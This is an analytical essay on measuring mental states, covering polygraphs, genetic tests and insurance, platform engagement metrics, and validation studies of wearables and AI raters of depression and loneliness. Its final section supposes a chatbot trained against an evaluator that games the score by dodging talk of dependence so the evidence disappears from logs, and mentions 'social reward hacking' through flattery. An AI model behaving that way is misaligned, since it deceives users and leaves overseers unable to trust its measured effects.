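American employers gave about two million polygraph tests a year by the mid-1980s, according to a widely quoted estimate. They screened applicants and questioned staff after thefts. An employer who turned away an honest applicant could usually hire someone else, so a mistake mostly harmed the applicant. The test could also be useful without being accurate. The US National Research Council noted in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that people who believe in the machine may confess to things they would otherwise have hidden.

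Massachusetts restricted employers' use of lie detector tests in 1959, and other states followed. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 then prohibited most private employers from requiring or requesting a test, and from punishing anyone who refused one. It made exceptions for security firms, some drug companies and investigations of specific losses. The Act also covered voice stress analyzers and similar devices, but because it banned only particular instruments, employers could still use written questionnaires to judge honesty.

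Congress exempted government employers altogether. The National Research Council later worked through an example of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom were spies. If a fairly accurate test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees.

This case fits Surden's theory only in part. Knowing whether an applicant was honest remained hard, but the polygraph made it cheap to get a verdict, and that was enough for many employers. Lawmakers also didn't need help spotting the problem early, since 67 years passed between Larson's machine and the federal law.

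### Genetic risk and insurance

Genetic tests can do harm because they are accurate. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that correct information can make everyone worse off if it arrives before they have had a chance to insure themselves.

Suppose everyone has $100,000 and a one-in-four chance of an illness that will cost $64,000. An insurer that breaks even charges each person $16,000, which leaves everyone with $84,000 whether or not they fall ill. Now suppose a free and perfect test reveals who will fall ill before anyone buys insurance. The healthy have no reason to buy it, and an insurer would have to charge the others the full $64,000. Three people in four end up with $100,000 and the fourth with $36,000.

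The average is still $84,000, but before the test each person faces a gamble that insurance would have removed. How bad this is depends on how much they dislike risk. If the value of money to a person rises with its square root, the gamble is worth

(0.75 × √100 + 0.25 × √36)² = 9² = 81

in thousands of dollars. The test has cost each person the equivalent of $3,000, although it was free and made no mistakes.

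The result holds only if people take the test before they insure, since those who insure first lose nothing. It also requires that the information have no other use, which is often untrue in medicine. If the test allowed free early treatment that cut the cost of the illness from $64,000 to less than about $55,600, people would be better off with the test even if it destroyed the insurance market.

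Genetic tests vary greatly in how well they predict disease. Since 1993, laboratories have been able to test directly for the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. People with a large enough mutation will almost certainly develop the disease if they live a normal lifespan. A harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene raises a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer from about 13% to roughly 60% or 70%. Most of the genetic variants that are common in the population are much less predictive.

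Surden used secret DNA sequencing as an example of conduct that only cost prevented. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost nearly $10 million in 2007, the year of the essay, and about $1,000 ten years later. Tests of single genes had been affordable for much longer, so they better show what insurers did when they could get the information. Mark Hall and Stephen Rich, who studied American health insurers in 2000, found almost no well-documented cases of insurers using genetic results from people without symptoms. A health insurer had little to gain, since a customer might change plans long before an inherited risk led to bills.

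In one of the clearest abuses, the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway took blood from workers who had reported carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist injury, and secretly tested it for a genetic trait that makes nerves vulnerable to pressure. The trait was far too rare to explain most such injuries. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued in 2001, and the railway stopped the tests and agreed to pay up to $2.2 million.

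The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. It also bars employers from using it in hiring and firing and, with some exceptions, from collecting it. Doctors can still order the tests. The law therefore comes close to the narrow replacement that Surden recommends. Congress hoped it would lead to more testing, because people had been avoiding useful tests for fear of discrimination.

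Congress also acted while sequencing a whole genome was still expensive. Such early action is rare, and Surden would have approved of it, but it makes it hard to know what the law prevented. Life insurance gives a rough comparison because the Act does not cover it, and life insurers can and sometimes do use a known genetic result against an applicant. They argue that a ban would let people with bad test results buy large policies at ordinary prices. Premiums would then rise, and customers at low risk would leave. In the earlier example, the premium would climb from $16,000 toward $64,000. This is less of a problem for employer health insurance, because healthy workers mostly stay in the group.

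### Clicks, watch time and satisfaction

Online platforms measure behavior and act on it much faster. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe how early recommendation systems, which choose what each user sees, often favored whatever people were most likely to click on. Clicks can be counted almost perfectly, but using them to measure what people value rewards misleading headlines. In response, companies added other signals, such as how long a reader stayed on a page, and later trained programs on examples that people had labeled as clickbait.

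What people click on can differ from what they want even when no one is deceiving them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people chose with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to follow the recommendations based on their choices, and they enjoyed the content more. But they felt less well off afterwards and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that judged the two systems by clicks in the first week would keep the one that was worse for users and for its own long-term business.

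In 2011, YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow argued that the company should stop trying to increase the number of videos people viewed and pursue "watch time, and only watch time". *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) uses interviews and company documents to reconstruct what followed. YouTube aimed for a billion hours of viewing a day. In 2016 alone, its engineers found about 150 improvements, some of which raised watch time by as little as 0.2%, an effect a questionnaire could hardly have detected. If each improvement had added only that much, the total increase would still have been about 35%.

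Watch time also had problems. Stray and colleagues warn that replacing clicks with time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to quantify. Google, which owns YouTube, later acknowledged that people who watch for longer are not necessarily having a good experience. From 2015 YouTube began asking users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and Stray reports that the answers became part of what the recommendation system optimized. But when YouTube's researchers described a version of the system in 2019, their examples of satisfaction were likes and ratings, which take almost no effort to record but are weaker evidence than a survey answer of whether someone was glad to have watched.

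Facebook announced in January 2018 that its product teams would pursue "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Its researchers had cited studies linking active use of social media to higher well-being and passive scrolling to lower well-being. The company asked a panel of thousands of people what they had found meaningful and built a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions. Like the persuasion researchers described earlier, Facebook avoided the cost of surveying everyone by questioning some people and making predictions about the rest.

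Even so, according to Stray, Facebook settled for a narrower substitute because general measures of well-being were too expensive to collect on that scale and did not readily fit the company's business. This is fairly direct evidence that being hard to measure keeps a human state out of an optimizer's objective. But Facebook said it wanted to improve users' well-being, so the difficulty of measuring it may have left them worse off.

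Both companies gave up some engagement. Facebook told investors that changes to its video recommendations had reduced use by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. YouTube stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos and lost half a percent of watch time among the affected users, but three months later their watch time had more than recovered. Neither company published evidence of what happened to people's well-being. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* points out that the Facebook Files, internal documents made public three years after Facebook's announcement, showed that social media services were still harming users in many ways. No law required either company to change its metrics or report the results.

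### How far three cases can carry the theory

Two of the three cases are well known because they ended in a federal law, which makes them a poor guide to how often cheap measurement causes trouble. When measurement became cheap and nobody exploited it, as seems to have happened with RFID readers and strangers' bags, there was no scandal or statute. The three cases can show that a pattern is possible, but not how common it is, and none has a control group of similar people whom the new instrument did not reach.

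The past cases also differ from the problem of loneliness, belief and trust because none shows a company using a good, cheap measure of a private mental state to change that state in millions of people. Employers used polygraphs mainly to decide whom to hire, and insurers would use genetic tests to sort customers. Measuring an inherited mutation does not change it. Only the platforms kept adjusting what they showed people in response to measurements of those people. Behavior was the cheapest thing for them to measure, and their measures of satisfaction and well-being came later and were weaker.

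The cases clearly show that an instrument does not have to be accurate for people to use it and harm others. Employers who used polygraphs and the railway that tested blood relied on poor instruments whose errors mostly hurt workers, while health insurers largely ignored far more accurate genetic tests. Who profits from a result and who is harmed by its mistakes may therefore predict use better than accuracy does. This is a reason to regulate an instrument before it becomes valid, as the European Union did when it banned most emotion recognition in workplaces.

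## Validation studies of wearables and phones

Watches and phones record heartbeats, movement and screen use, and software infers mental states from these data. Researchers test the inferences by comparing them with the same people's self-reports. So far, agreement is good for sleep, modest for depression and anxiety, and close to zero for moment-to-moment stress. There is too little evidence to conclude that phones detect loneliness better than chance.

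### From sensor to score

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google system that predicts health conditions from Fitbit and Pixel watch data. Like most such systems, it turns measurements taken at the wrist into a claim about the wearer's mind in four steps.

1. Sensors record raw signals. Google uses five sensors, including a light that tracks the pulse through the skin and an accelerometer that tracks movement.
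2. Software condenses the signals into features. For each minute the system has up to 34 numbers, such as average heart rate, steps and skin temperature. The raw signals are not kept, which saves battery and storage.
3. Researchers ask some wearers to fill in a questionnaire, and fit a model that predicts their answers from the features.
4. The model gives a predicted score to other wearers, who never have to see the questionnaire.

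These studies treat questionnaire answers as correct, so the model reproduces any errors in them, including those caused by reluctance to admit to symptoms. Such studies cannot show that the model is more accurate than the questionnaire, because they count every disagreement as the model's error. A company also needs new questionnaire answers from time to time to check that the model still works.

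### Loneliness among 88 students

Wu and colleagues collected seven kinds of phone data from students at the University of Melbourne: app use, battery, calls, typing, location, messages and screen activity. Of the 151 participants, 88 had enough data. The researchers calculated 76 features for each day of the two weeks before a loneliness questionnaire, or 1,064 per questionnaire. They then fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the loneliness scores. Its predictions were off by an average of 3.29 points in week 7 and 3.98 points in week 17, on a scale from 8 to 32.

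These errors can be compared with those from guessing the average score for every student, without phone data. If scores follow a bell curve, that guess is typically off by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the model is more accurate only if the standard deviation was above 4.1 points in week 7 and above 5.0 in week 17. Wu and colleagues do not report the standard deviation. In the ChatGPT experiment described earlier, it was equivalent to 6.2 points, which would make the model clearly more accurate than guessing. But students at one university may well differ less from one another than adults in general. With a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the guess would typically be off by 3.6, so the model would be more accurate than guessing in week 7 but less accurate in week 17.

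Predicting that each student's week 17 score will equal their week 7 score sets a harder baseline for the phone model. If the two scores correlated at 0.67, the figure found when Chinese students retook the scale within four weeks, this prediction would have an error of about 0.65 standard deviations. That is 2.9 points if the standard deviation was 4.5, and 4.0 points if it was 6.2. The phone model's error of 3.98 points is larger than the first figure and about equal to the second.

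The reported errors are also somewhat too low, because Wu and colleagues removed features one at a time and reported the lowest error they reached, without testing the result on a separate group of students. This left six features in week 7 and eleven in week 17, with none in common. They include the shortest time the phone stayed unlocked on day 4 and the average delay between keystrokes on day 3. There is no obvious reason why typing on one particular day would reveal loneliness, so some of these features were probably selected by chance. The researchers emphasize a broader and more plausible pattern, that screen use dominates both lists.

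They also gave the data to a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one kind at a time, and asked it to fill in the questionnaire as the student would. Its average errors ranged from 7.4 to 11.1 points, mostly because it overestimated how lonely the students were. When the researchers added each student's phone data and answers from week 7, the errors fell to between 5.2 and 7.2. Copying the week 7 answers would probably have been more accurate, with an average error of 4.9 even if the scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 and the two sets correlated at only 0.5.

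### Stress and the arousal problem

In *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial product on a larger scale. For three months, 781 students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4, a fitness watch that computes a stress score. An app also questioned the students four times a day for 85 days, according to the project's design paper, *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*. Each survey took a minute or two and expired after 20 minutes, so the answers describe how people felt at the time. A typical question was "How sad are you right now", answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

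The watch's sleep measurements matched the students' own reports well, but its tiredness measurements matched less well. For most students, its stress score had almost no relation to the stress they reported.

In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) had 60 people alternate between rest and mentally stressful tasks in a laboratory. The stress score from the same model of watch differed clearly between rest and stress. But it barely helped predict how stressed people felt, and plain heart rate did better.

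Garmin's score relies largely on heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between heartbeats. These reflect arousal, the body's general state of alertness. Arousal rises with fear and anger but also with delight, exercise and coffee, a weakness the score shares with the polygraph. According to Android Authority, Eiko Fried, one of the researchers behind the student study, told the press that a Garmin had reported stress during a gym workout and during a chat with an old friend at a wedding.

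A more precise sensor would still not distinguish stress from other causes of arousal. Suppose a watch detects arousal perfectly, and its wearer is stressed for 10% of the day, happily excited for another 10% and exercising for another 10%. Only one in three high readings would then indicate stress. Ruling out exercise with the accelerometer would raise this to one in two. To distinguish stress at an exam from excitement at a wedding, the software would need data on where the wearer is or what people there are saying.

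Siepe and colleagues suggest that the watch's readings and the students' reports may measure different things under the same name, since people's bodies can be under strain that they don't notice or wouldn't call stress. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the watch is wrong and the students are right. But for a company that wants to know how its users feel, bodily strain is only a proxy.

### Five million people and twelve thousand

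Two projects from 2026 appear to conflict on how much it would help to have more data. Google pretrained its SensorFM model on ten weeks of data from each of five million people. Pretraining needed no questionnaires, because the model learned by filling in parts of each day's record that the researchers had hidden. The researchers then used questionnaires and health histories from 13,985 other people to test the model on 35 prediction tasks, eight of which concerned mental health.

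Narayanswamy and colleagues score yes-or-no tasks by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. For questionnaire scores, they report the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The largest model had a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on data from a thousand times as many people.

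| Task | Measure | Demographic facts only | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score of 10 or more | AUC | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Anxiety score of 10 or more | AUC | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Stress score of 14 or more | AUC | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Diagnosis of depression or anxiety | AUC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Medication for depression or anxiety | AUC | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
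| Depression score | Correlation | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Anxiety score | Correlation | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Stress score | Correlation | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The largest model did best on all eight tasks, so scale clearly helped, but the average error on the 0-to-24 depression scale fell only from 4.23 points to 3.95. Much of what the model predicts can also be predicted without a watch, from facts such as age. It did best at detecting medication, possibly because some antidepressants change the heart rate, in which case it is detecting the drug's effects more than the person's mood.

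None of the 35 tasks covered loneliness, belief or trust. Depression is also easier to estimate from watch data than those would be, because the questionnaire asks about poor sleep, tiredness and unusually slow or restless movement as well as sadness. A watch measures some of these almost directly.

*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) released data from 11,894 users of iPhones and Apple Watches and compared eight prediction methods on it. Five of the tasks were to predict people's answers to questions about mood and well-being, such as how satisfied they were with their lives. The best correlation between predicted and actual answers ranged from about 0.13 to 0.21, depending on the question. In a smaller group used to test Google's Gemini models, the best correlations were 0.16 to 0.27. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 0.27 for life satisfaction, but its predictions of who felt depressed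 were negatively correlated with people's answers (−0.17).

On these five questions, a simple linear model nearly tied with the best of the other models, which included a rebuilt version of an earlier Google system. The linear model used only the average and spread of each sensor's readings, plus age, sex and body mass index. The comparison slightly favors it because the other models did not receive those last three inputs.

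The gap between 0.45 and 0.2 has several likely causes besides the number of participants. Google's watches recorded more about the body, including skin temperature and skin conductance. Its mental health participants took part for four weeks, while half of the people in OpenMHC contributed eight days of data or less. Google also predicted total scores from questionnaires with several items, whereas OpenMHC used single questions and sorted the answers into four levels, which makes the target noisier. When 3,115 OpenMHC participants answered a question about their sense of purpose twice, about 15 weeks apart on average, only 31% gave the same answer, so no model could have predicted both answers well from stable habits.

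### One person, a group, and one person over time

These instruments are weak at judging one person at a single point in time. About 29% of Google's participants scored 10 or more on the depression questionnaire. If the largest model picked the 292 people in every 1,000 whom it ranked as most depressed, and its scores followed bell curves, about 148 of them would have scored 10 or more. Picking at random would find 85. The predictions could help a clinic decide whom to ask first, and Narayanswamy and colleagues recommend them for screening but not as a replacement for diagnosis.

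Even weak predictions can be passed to a system that talks to people. The same researchers gave SensorFM's predictions, including an estimated depression score, to a health assistant running on Gemini, which wrote summaries for 31 people. Four doctors rated the summaries that used the predictions higher than summaries based only on demographic facts and ordinary watch data, without knowing which were which. The doctors had no actual depression scores to check the estimates against, so their ratings do not show that the estimates were right.

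The prospects are better for groups, since even a correlation of 0.2 can be enough to guide decisions about a product with millions of users, as the earlier calculation showed. But the model has to keep working when the group changes. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, note that models that do well in one study can be hardly better than a simple baseline in the next, because habits and devices differ and events such as the pandemic change both. They have a language model first describe a person's weeks in words, such as a routine breaking down, and then predict anxiety or depression from the description alone. On studies the model had not trained on, this reduced errors by a modest 3% to 10% compared with the best earlier methods that did not use language models.

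Success at comparing people does not carry over to following one person over time. SensorFM's correlation of 0.46 for stress means that people with certain patterns of sleep and movement tend to report more stress in general. Narayanswamy and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the model can tell one person's bad days from their good ones. Siepe and colleagues tested changes within each person and found almost no link between sensor data and stress for most students, though the strength of the link varied from one student to another.

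*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* reports on 245 people with depression who answered 23,812 short surveys about their mood, motivation and interest in activities. Models trained on data from 195 of them predicted the other 50 people's answers better than chance on 11 of 15 questions. Predictions can beat chance, however, and still be far too inaccurate for anyone to act on.

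A model fitted to one person might do better, but that person first has to report their own feelings to train it. In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, participants rated their sadness, happiness, stress and other feelings once a day for up to a year while their phones recorded movement and location. Few customers would do this for a company, so the difficulty of getting frequent self-reports also makes personal models hard to train.

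### Whether scale will close the gap

SensorFM's results were still improving at the largest size. The correlation with depression scores rose by about 0.05 with each of the last two tenfold increases in people and model size. About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025). Training on data from all of them would mean almost two more tenfold increases. If the trend held, the correlation would reach about 0.55, and the typical error would be 16% smaller than from guessing the average score for everyone, compared with 11% smaller now. Even then, scaling alone would leave a watch far too inaccurate to replace the questionnaire.

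Google's model learned from only 4,241 people's depression questionnaires, and more would probably help. It also worked from one-minute summaries, which lose detail about individual heartbeats and small movements. OpenMHC gives a reason to doubt that finer detail would improve mood predictions much. When Schuetz and colleagues gave one model hourly instead of minute-by-minute data, its overall advantage over the linear model fell from 16.6% to 4.5%, but its advantage on the mood questions rose from 3.5% to 8.7%. That comparison covered only 620 people, so the rise may be due to chance.

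Comparing targets within the same data gives better evidence that something is missing from the signal. As SensorFM grew, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual values rose from 0.45 to 0.81 for body mass index and from 0.72 to 0.92 for age, but only from 0.32 to 0.45 for depression. The larger model evidently extracted far more from the sensors when the information was there. Some of the shortfall for depression must come from noise in the questionnaire, but a questionnaire reliable enough for comparing groups would allow correlations well above 0.45.

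Loneliness is probably even harder to measure, because it depends on how people feel about the company they have. One item on the eight-item loneliness scale is "People are around me but not with me", and a phone's location record cannot distinguish being around people from being with them in this sense. Two people who spend Saturday at home, one content and the other miserable, may have the same pulse, step count and screen time, but their messages to friends that evening are more likely to differ.

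## Validation studies of text analysis and AI evaluators

Some programs estimate people's mental states from what those people write or say. The programs' scores agree fairly well with other measures of distress, but only weakly with loneliness questionnaires. The scores also depend heavily on seemingly minor technical choices, such as which language model the programs use.

### Three ways to score a message

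Suppose a student writes to a chatbot: "My friends all went home for the break. At least I can talk to you."

The simplest method counts words from fixed lists, such as social or negative words. A social list would probably include "friends", "talk" and "you", which make up 3 of the message's 15 words, or 20%. None of the words would be on a negative list. Lonelier people tend to use fewer social words, so the count suggests that this student is not lonely. The count doesn't reflect that the friends have left.

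Researchers can instead use text from people who have also filled in a questionnaire to fit a model that gives each word or phrase a weight. On the loneliness scale from 8 to 32, the model might start at 16, subtract 0.5 for "friends", and add 1.5 for "at least" and 2 for "talk to you", so a text with all three would score 19. The weights may not carry over to a new setting, since "talk to you" could be a sign of loneliness in a message to a chatbot but only politeness in a phone interview.

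A language model can rate the message without any such examples. Researchers give it the message and a questionnaire item, such as "I lack companionship", and ask it to answer as the writer would. It might assign a probability of 10% to the answer 1 (never), 30% to 2, 45% to 3 and 15% to 4 (always). The score is 2.65 if researchers use the average and 3 if they use the most likely answer. The model can take into account that the friends have left, but fifteen words are too few to show whether the student is miserable or enjoying a quiet week.

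### Loneliness and distress

*Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech and Language* (Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues, 2026) analyzed telephone interviews with 310 older adults who had also reported how lonely they were. Predictions from word lists correlated with the loneliness scores at 0.27. Adding common phrases and topics raised this to 0.28, and adding voice features such as pitch and loudness raised it to 0.30.

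A correlation of 0.30 reduces the typical error in a guess about one person's loneliness by about 5%. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, a company comparing two versions of a product would still do better to score everyone's speech this way than to send a survey that fewer than 9% of users answer.

Lonelier people expressed more uncertainty and used more negative words, but among Black participants, no word-list category was significantly associated with high loneliness. Khandode and colleagues suspect that the lists miss culturally specific ways of expressing loneliness. A company relying on such lists would be worse at singling out lonely Black users and at noticing if its product was harming them.

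Agreement is higher for depression, but some of the most impressive figures come from a flawed design. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, recruited 110 people at a university. Each gave a life-history interview and then answered ten diagnostic questions about depression, which the interviewer scored. The researchers had language models estimate the diagnostic score from each interview separately. They also compared the models' estimates of depression with a questionnaire that the participants had filled in. These are the correlations for GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023:

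| What the model read | Correlation with the diagnostic score | Correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the diagnostic questions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Life-history interview | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The agreement of 0.90 between the model and the interviewer is so high because both scored the same answers. If someone says they have felt hopeless for two weeks, both will mark the symptom as present. Comparing the model with the questionnaire removes this advantage.

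The 0.57 correlation is better evidence, and quite strong. The questionnaire correlated with the diagnostic score at 0.58, so a model reading someone's life story did about as well as asking that person directly. But the life-history interview included questions about sleep, eating and mental health, and people rarely give a chatbot such an orderly account of themselves. Li and colleagues cite an older study in which a model reading Facebook posts reached only 0.37, which may be a better guide to what ordinary messages reveal.

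A program can also measure distress well without distinguishing one kind from another. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) describes a study of people's written answers about depression and worry. Scores computed from the text correlated at up to 0.83 with a standard depression scale, but the text-based scores for depression and worry correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.95. A loneliness score could likewise reflect general unhappiness.

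### How the choice of instrument changes the result

In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) built 880 AI raters by combining 11 language models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules. Each rater scored the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared these scores with the participants' answers to a depression questionnaire. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%.

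Two of the models were almost equally good at ranking people, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but one flagged 24 of every 100 people as probably depressed and the other flagged 80. The correct number, based on the questionnaire, was 30. Lin also changed the answer letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". This typically moved the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points, even though the interviews were the same.

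Part of the problem is easy to fix. When Lin used 40 participants' questionnaires to reset each rater's threshold, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. Two raters still disagreed on one participant in five. The study used only fairly small models, without written reasoning, so the best current models may do better. The larger models in the study ranked people more accurately but still varied widely in how many they flagged.

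A misplaced threshold matters more to a clinic than to a company optimizing a chatbot. If a rater adds three points to everyone's score, the clinic will send too many patients for assessment, but the points cancel out when the company compares two versions of the chatbot. A bigger problem for the company is a rater that responds to something else the change affects. Lin's raters flagged talkative people more often than their questionnaires warranted, so a feature that encouraged people to write more could appear to make them depressed.

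Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same sentence scores, depending on how they combine them. Ryan Sangbaek Kim analyzed 351,734 stories about relationships from public online forums to find out whether more elaborate stories are also more emotional. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), a post on Springer Nature's research blog, Kim compares three ways of combining sentence scores into one emotion score per story.

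| Summary of the sentence scores | A story with sentences at +0.9, −0.9, +0.1 and −0.1 | Correlation with complexity across all stories |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the net score | 0 | −0.061 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 0.50 | 0.186 |
| Root mean square, which gives extra weight to strong emotion | 0.64 | 0.220 |

The invented story in the middle column swings between joy and despair, but its net score is zero because the two cancel out. The net score alone would suggest that elaborate stories are, if anything, very slightly less emotional. The other two summaries weakly link elaborate stories with more emotion. The analysis included no questionnaires from the writers, so it cannot show which summary is closest to what they felt.

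Researchers can also misread a score because of its name. *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)* (Kim, 2026) describes its emotional score as a measure of polarity, which runs from negative to positive. *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives* (Kim, 2026) appears to use the same score as a measure of intensity. If the score measures polarity, a desperately unhappy story gets a low score and is counted as unemotional.

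### Emotional reliance in chat logs

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional reliance on an AI as how much people turn to it for emotional support and help managing their feelings. Reliance becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. Chat logs contain only some of the evidence of overreliance. A user may tell a chatbot "I can't function without you", but the log will not show whether they also phoned a friend that evening.

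For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a large-scale study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers. Each is a question about a conversation, which a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers test for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 test for specific cues, such as a user's distress when the chatbot is unavailable or the chatbot's use of a pet name. To save computing, the researchers ran these 20 only on conversations that a related broad classifier had flagged.

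Automated classifiers applied about 36 million labels to more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading the conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people rarely triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could therefore miss a serious change in those few.

The researchers also surveyed users and compared the answers of about 400 of them with the classifiers' results. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness, dependence and affection. This comparison shows a difference between groups, but not how often a classifier is right about a particular person. Phang and colleagues present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise readings of individual conversations.

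They ran the same classifiers on 31,857 conversations from the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier. Participants who reported more loneliness at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations. Those who began with more emotional dependence or problematic use did not show this pattern. Heavy users triggered the classifiers more and reported more dependence, but the company could have identified them from minutes of use alone.

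Some classifiers read the chatbot's replies, and an engaging voice triggered these classifiers more often than a neutral voice did. Users' messages showed no such pattern. A score that combined both sides of the conversation could therefore rise when only the chatbot had changed.

It is also unclear what standard the classifiers should be judged against. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, instructs its AI rater to look for distress or dysfunction when the AI is unavailable, and not to mistake heavy use for dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' accounts of their own dependence did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time. A classifier could therefore disagree with a questionnaire because the questionnaire is wrong.

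### What text can reveal about trust

Someone worried about a mole might tell a chatbot "I don't really trust AI", feel reassured by its answer anyway, and cancel a doctor's appointment. Their stated trust is low, but their reliance is high, and so is their felt trust, meaning their willingness to be vulnerable to what someone or something else does.

What people say about trusting a chatbot differs from what they do because their statements depend partly on how they want to appear, while their actions depend on the alternatives. A person who cannot get a doctor's appointment for six weeks may follow a chatbot's advice despite doubting it. Another may fully trust the chatbot but still see a doctor because a mistake could be fatal.

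Text is most informative about stated trust, since people sometimes say whether they trust something. It reveals reliance only when the user reports back or the chatbot carries out the action, for example by cancelling an appointment. Otherwise, the log doesn't show whether the user followed the advice. Researchers have to infer felt trust from indirect, ambiguous signs. A user who asks for sources, for instance, may doubt the answer or may need the sources for an essay.

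*Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items Using the Information-Determined Scoring (IDS) Framework* (2025) describes a method that could improve surveys of trust. A language model scores people's free-text answers, and researchers add the scores to a questionnaire as extra items. The paper applies the method to depression and suggests trust in government as another use. Even if it worked there, it would mainly improve the measurement of stated trust, because the questionnaire and the free text both record what people say. To test whether text reveals reliance, researchers would have to observe what people do after reading the advice.

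### Simulated participants

Language models can also answer a questionnaire in a person's place. A company could use this to try out changes without asking anyone, though it would learn nothing new about how that person feels today.

A digital twin is a language model that is given a person's earlier survey answers and other details, then asked to answer new questions as that person would. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared twins with the people they imitated. On 17 tasks, the twins' average accuracy was between 68% and 72%, depending on the model. But for most individual questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers was below 0.30. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people often give the same answer. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a model that says yes for everyone is right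 70% of the time but cannot identify who would say no.

The twins were also too rational. Zhang and Ma tested them for 16 effects, mostly biases in judgment, that earlier experiments had found in the human participants, and the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but twins built on five of the models refused it less than 10% of the time. The twins were insensitive to time as well. With survey data from the COVID-19 pandemic, telling the models the date and recent events hardly improved the models' predictions.

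Twins given a person's answers to personality-related questions predicted personality scores much better than twins given only facts such as age and sex.

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, tested whether simulated people change realistically from day to day. They wrote a story of six working days for each of 300 imaginary employees, then had language models rate each employee's trust in their team, engagement, creativity and sense of safety at the end of every day. Earlier research on humans had found how these states relate to traits and events. For example, more conscientious employees should be more engaged. Across the 34 models that completed the task, an average of 84.3% of the relationships pointed in the same direction as in the human research.

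The models did much worse at reproducing how the four states rise and fall together within one person, and larger models were not reliably better. Vaid and Whillans compared the results with published averages, so the study does not show whether a simulation could track any real employee's states.

These weaknesses limit what a company could learn from simulated users. It could test hundreds of changes on them for little more than the cost of computing. But simulations are least reliable for questions about change within a person, such as whether a new feature makes people lonelier.

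### Training a system against an AI evaluator

All of these validation studies used text that people produced before anyone optimized the score. Once a company trains a chatbot to improve the score, as researchers did with the reward model that predicts belief change, the chatbot influences the text the evaluator reads.

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to reduce signs of dependence in users. The chatbot could encourage users to see their friends, which might make them less dependent. It could stop using pet names, which would improve any score that counts them. Or it could change the subject whenever users begin to say how much they need it. Those users would remain just as dependent, but the evidence would disappear from the log. Training would favor whichever behavior raised the reward most easily. Phang and colleagues use the term *social reward hacking* for a related problem, in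 which an AI uses social cues such as flattery or mirroring to get better ratings from users.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the result could be. Suppose 10% of users are dependent, and a classifier flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else, which comes to 12.5% of all users. After training, it flags 6%. If the classifier still works as before, only 1.3% of users are now dependent. But its scores cannot distinguish this from a case in which 10% are still dependent and the classifier now catches only 15% of them, because it would flag 6% of users in that case too.

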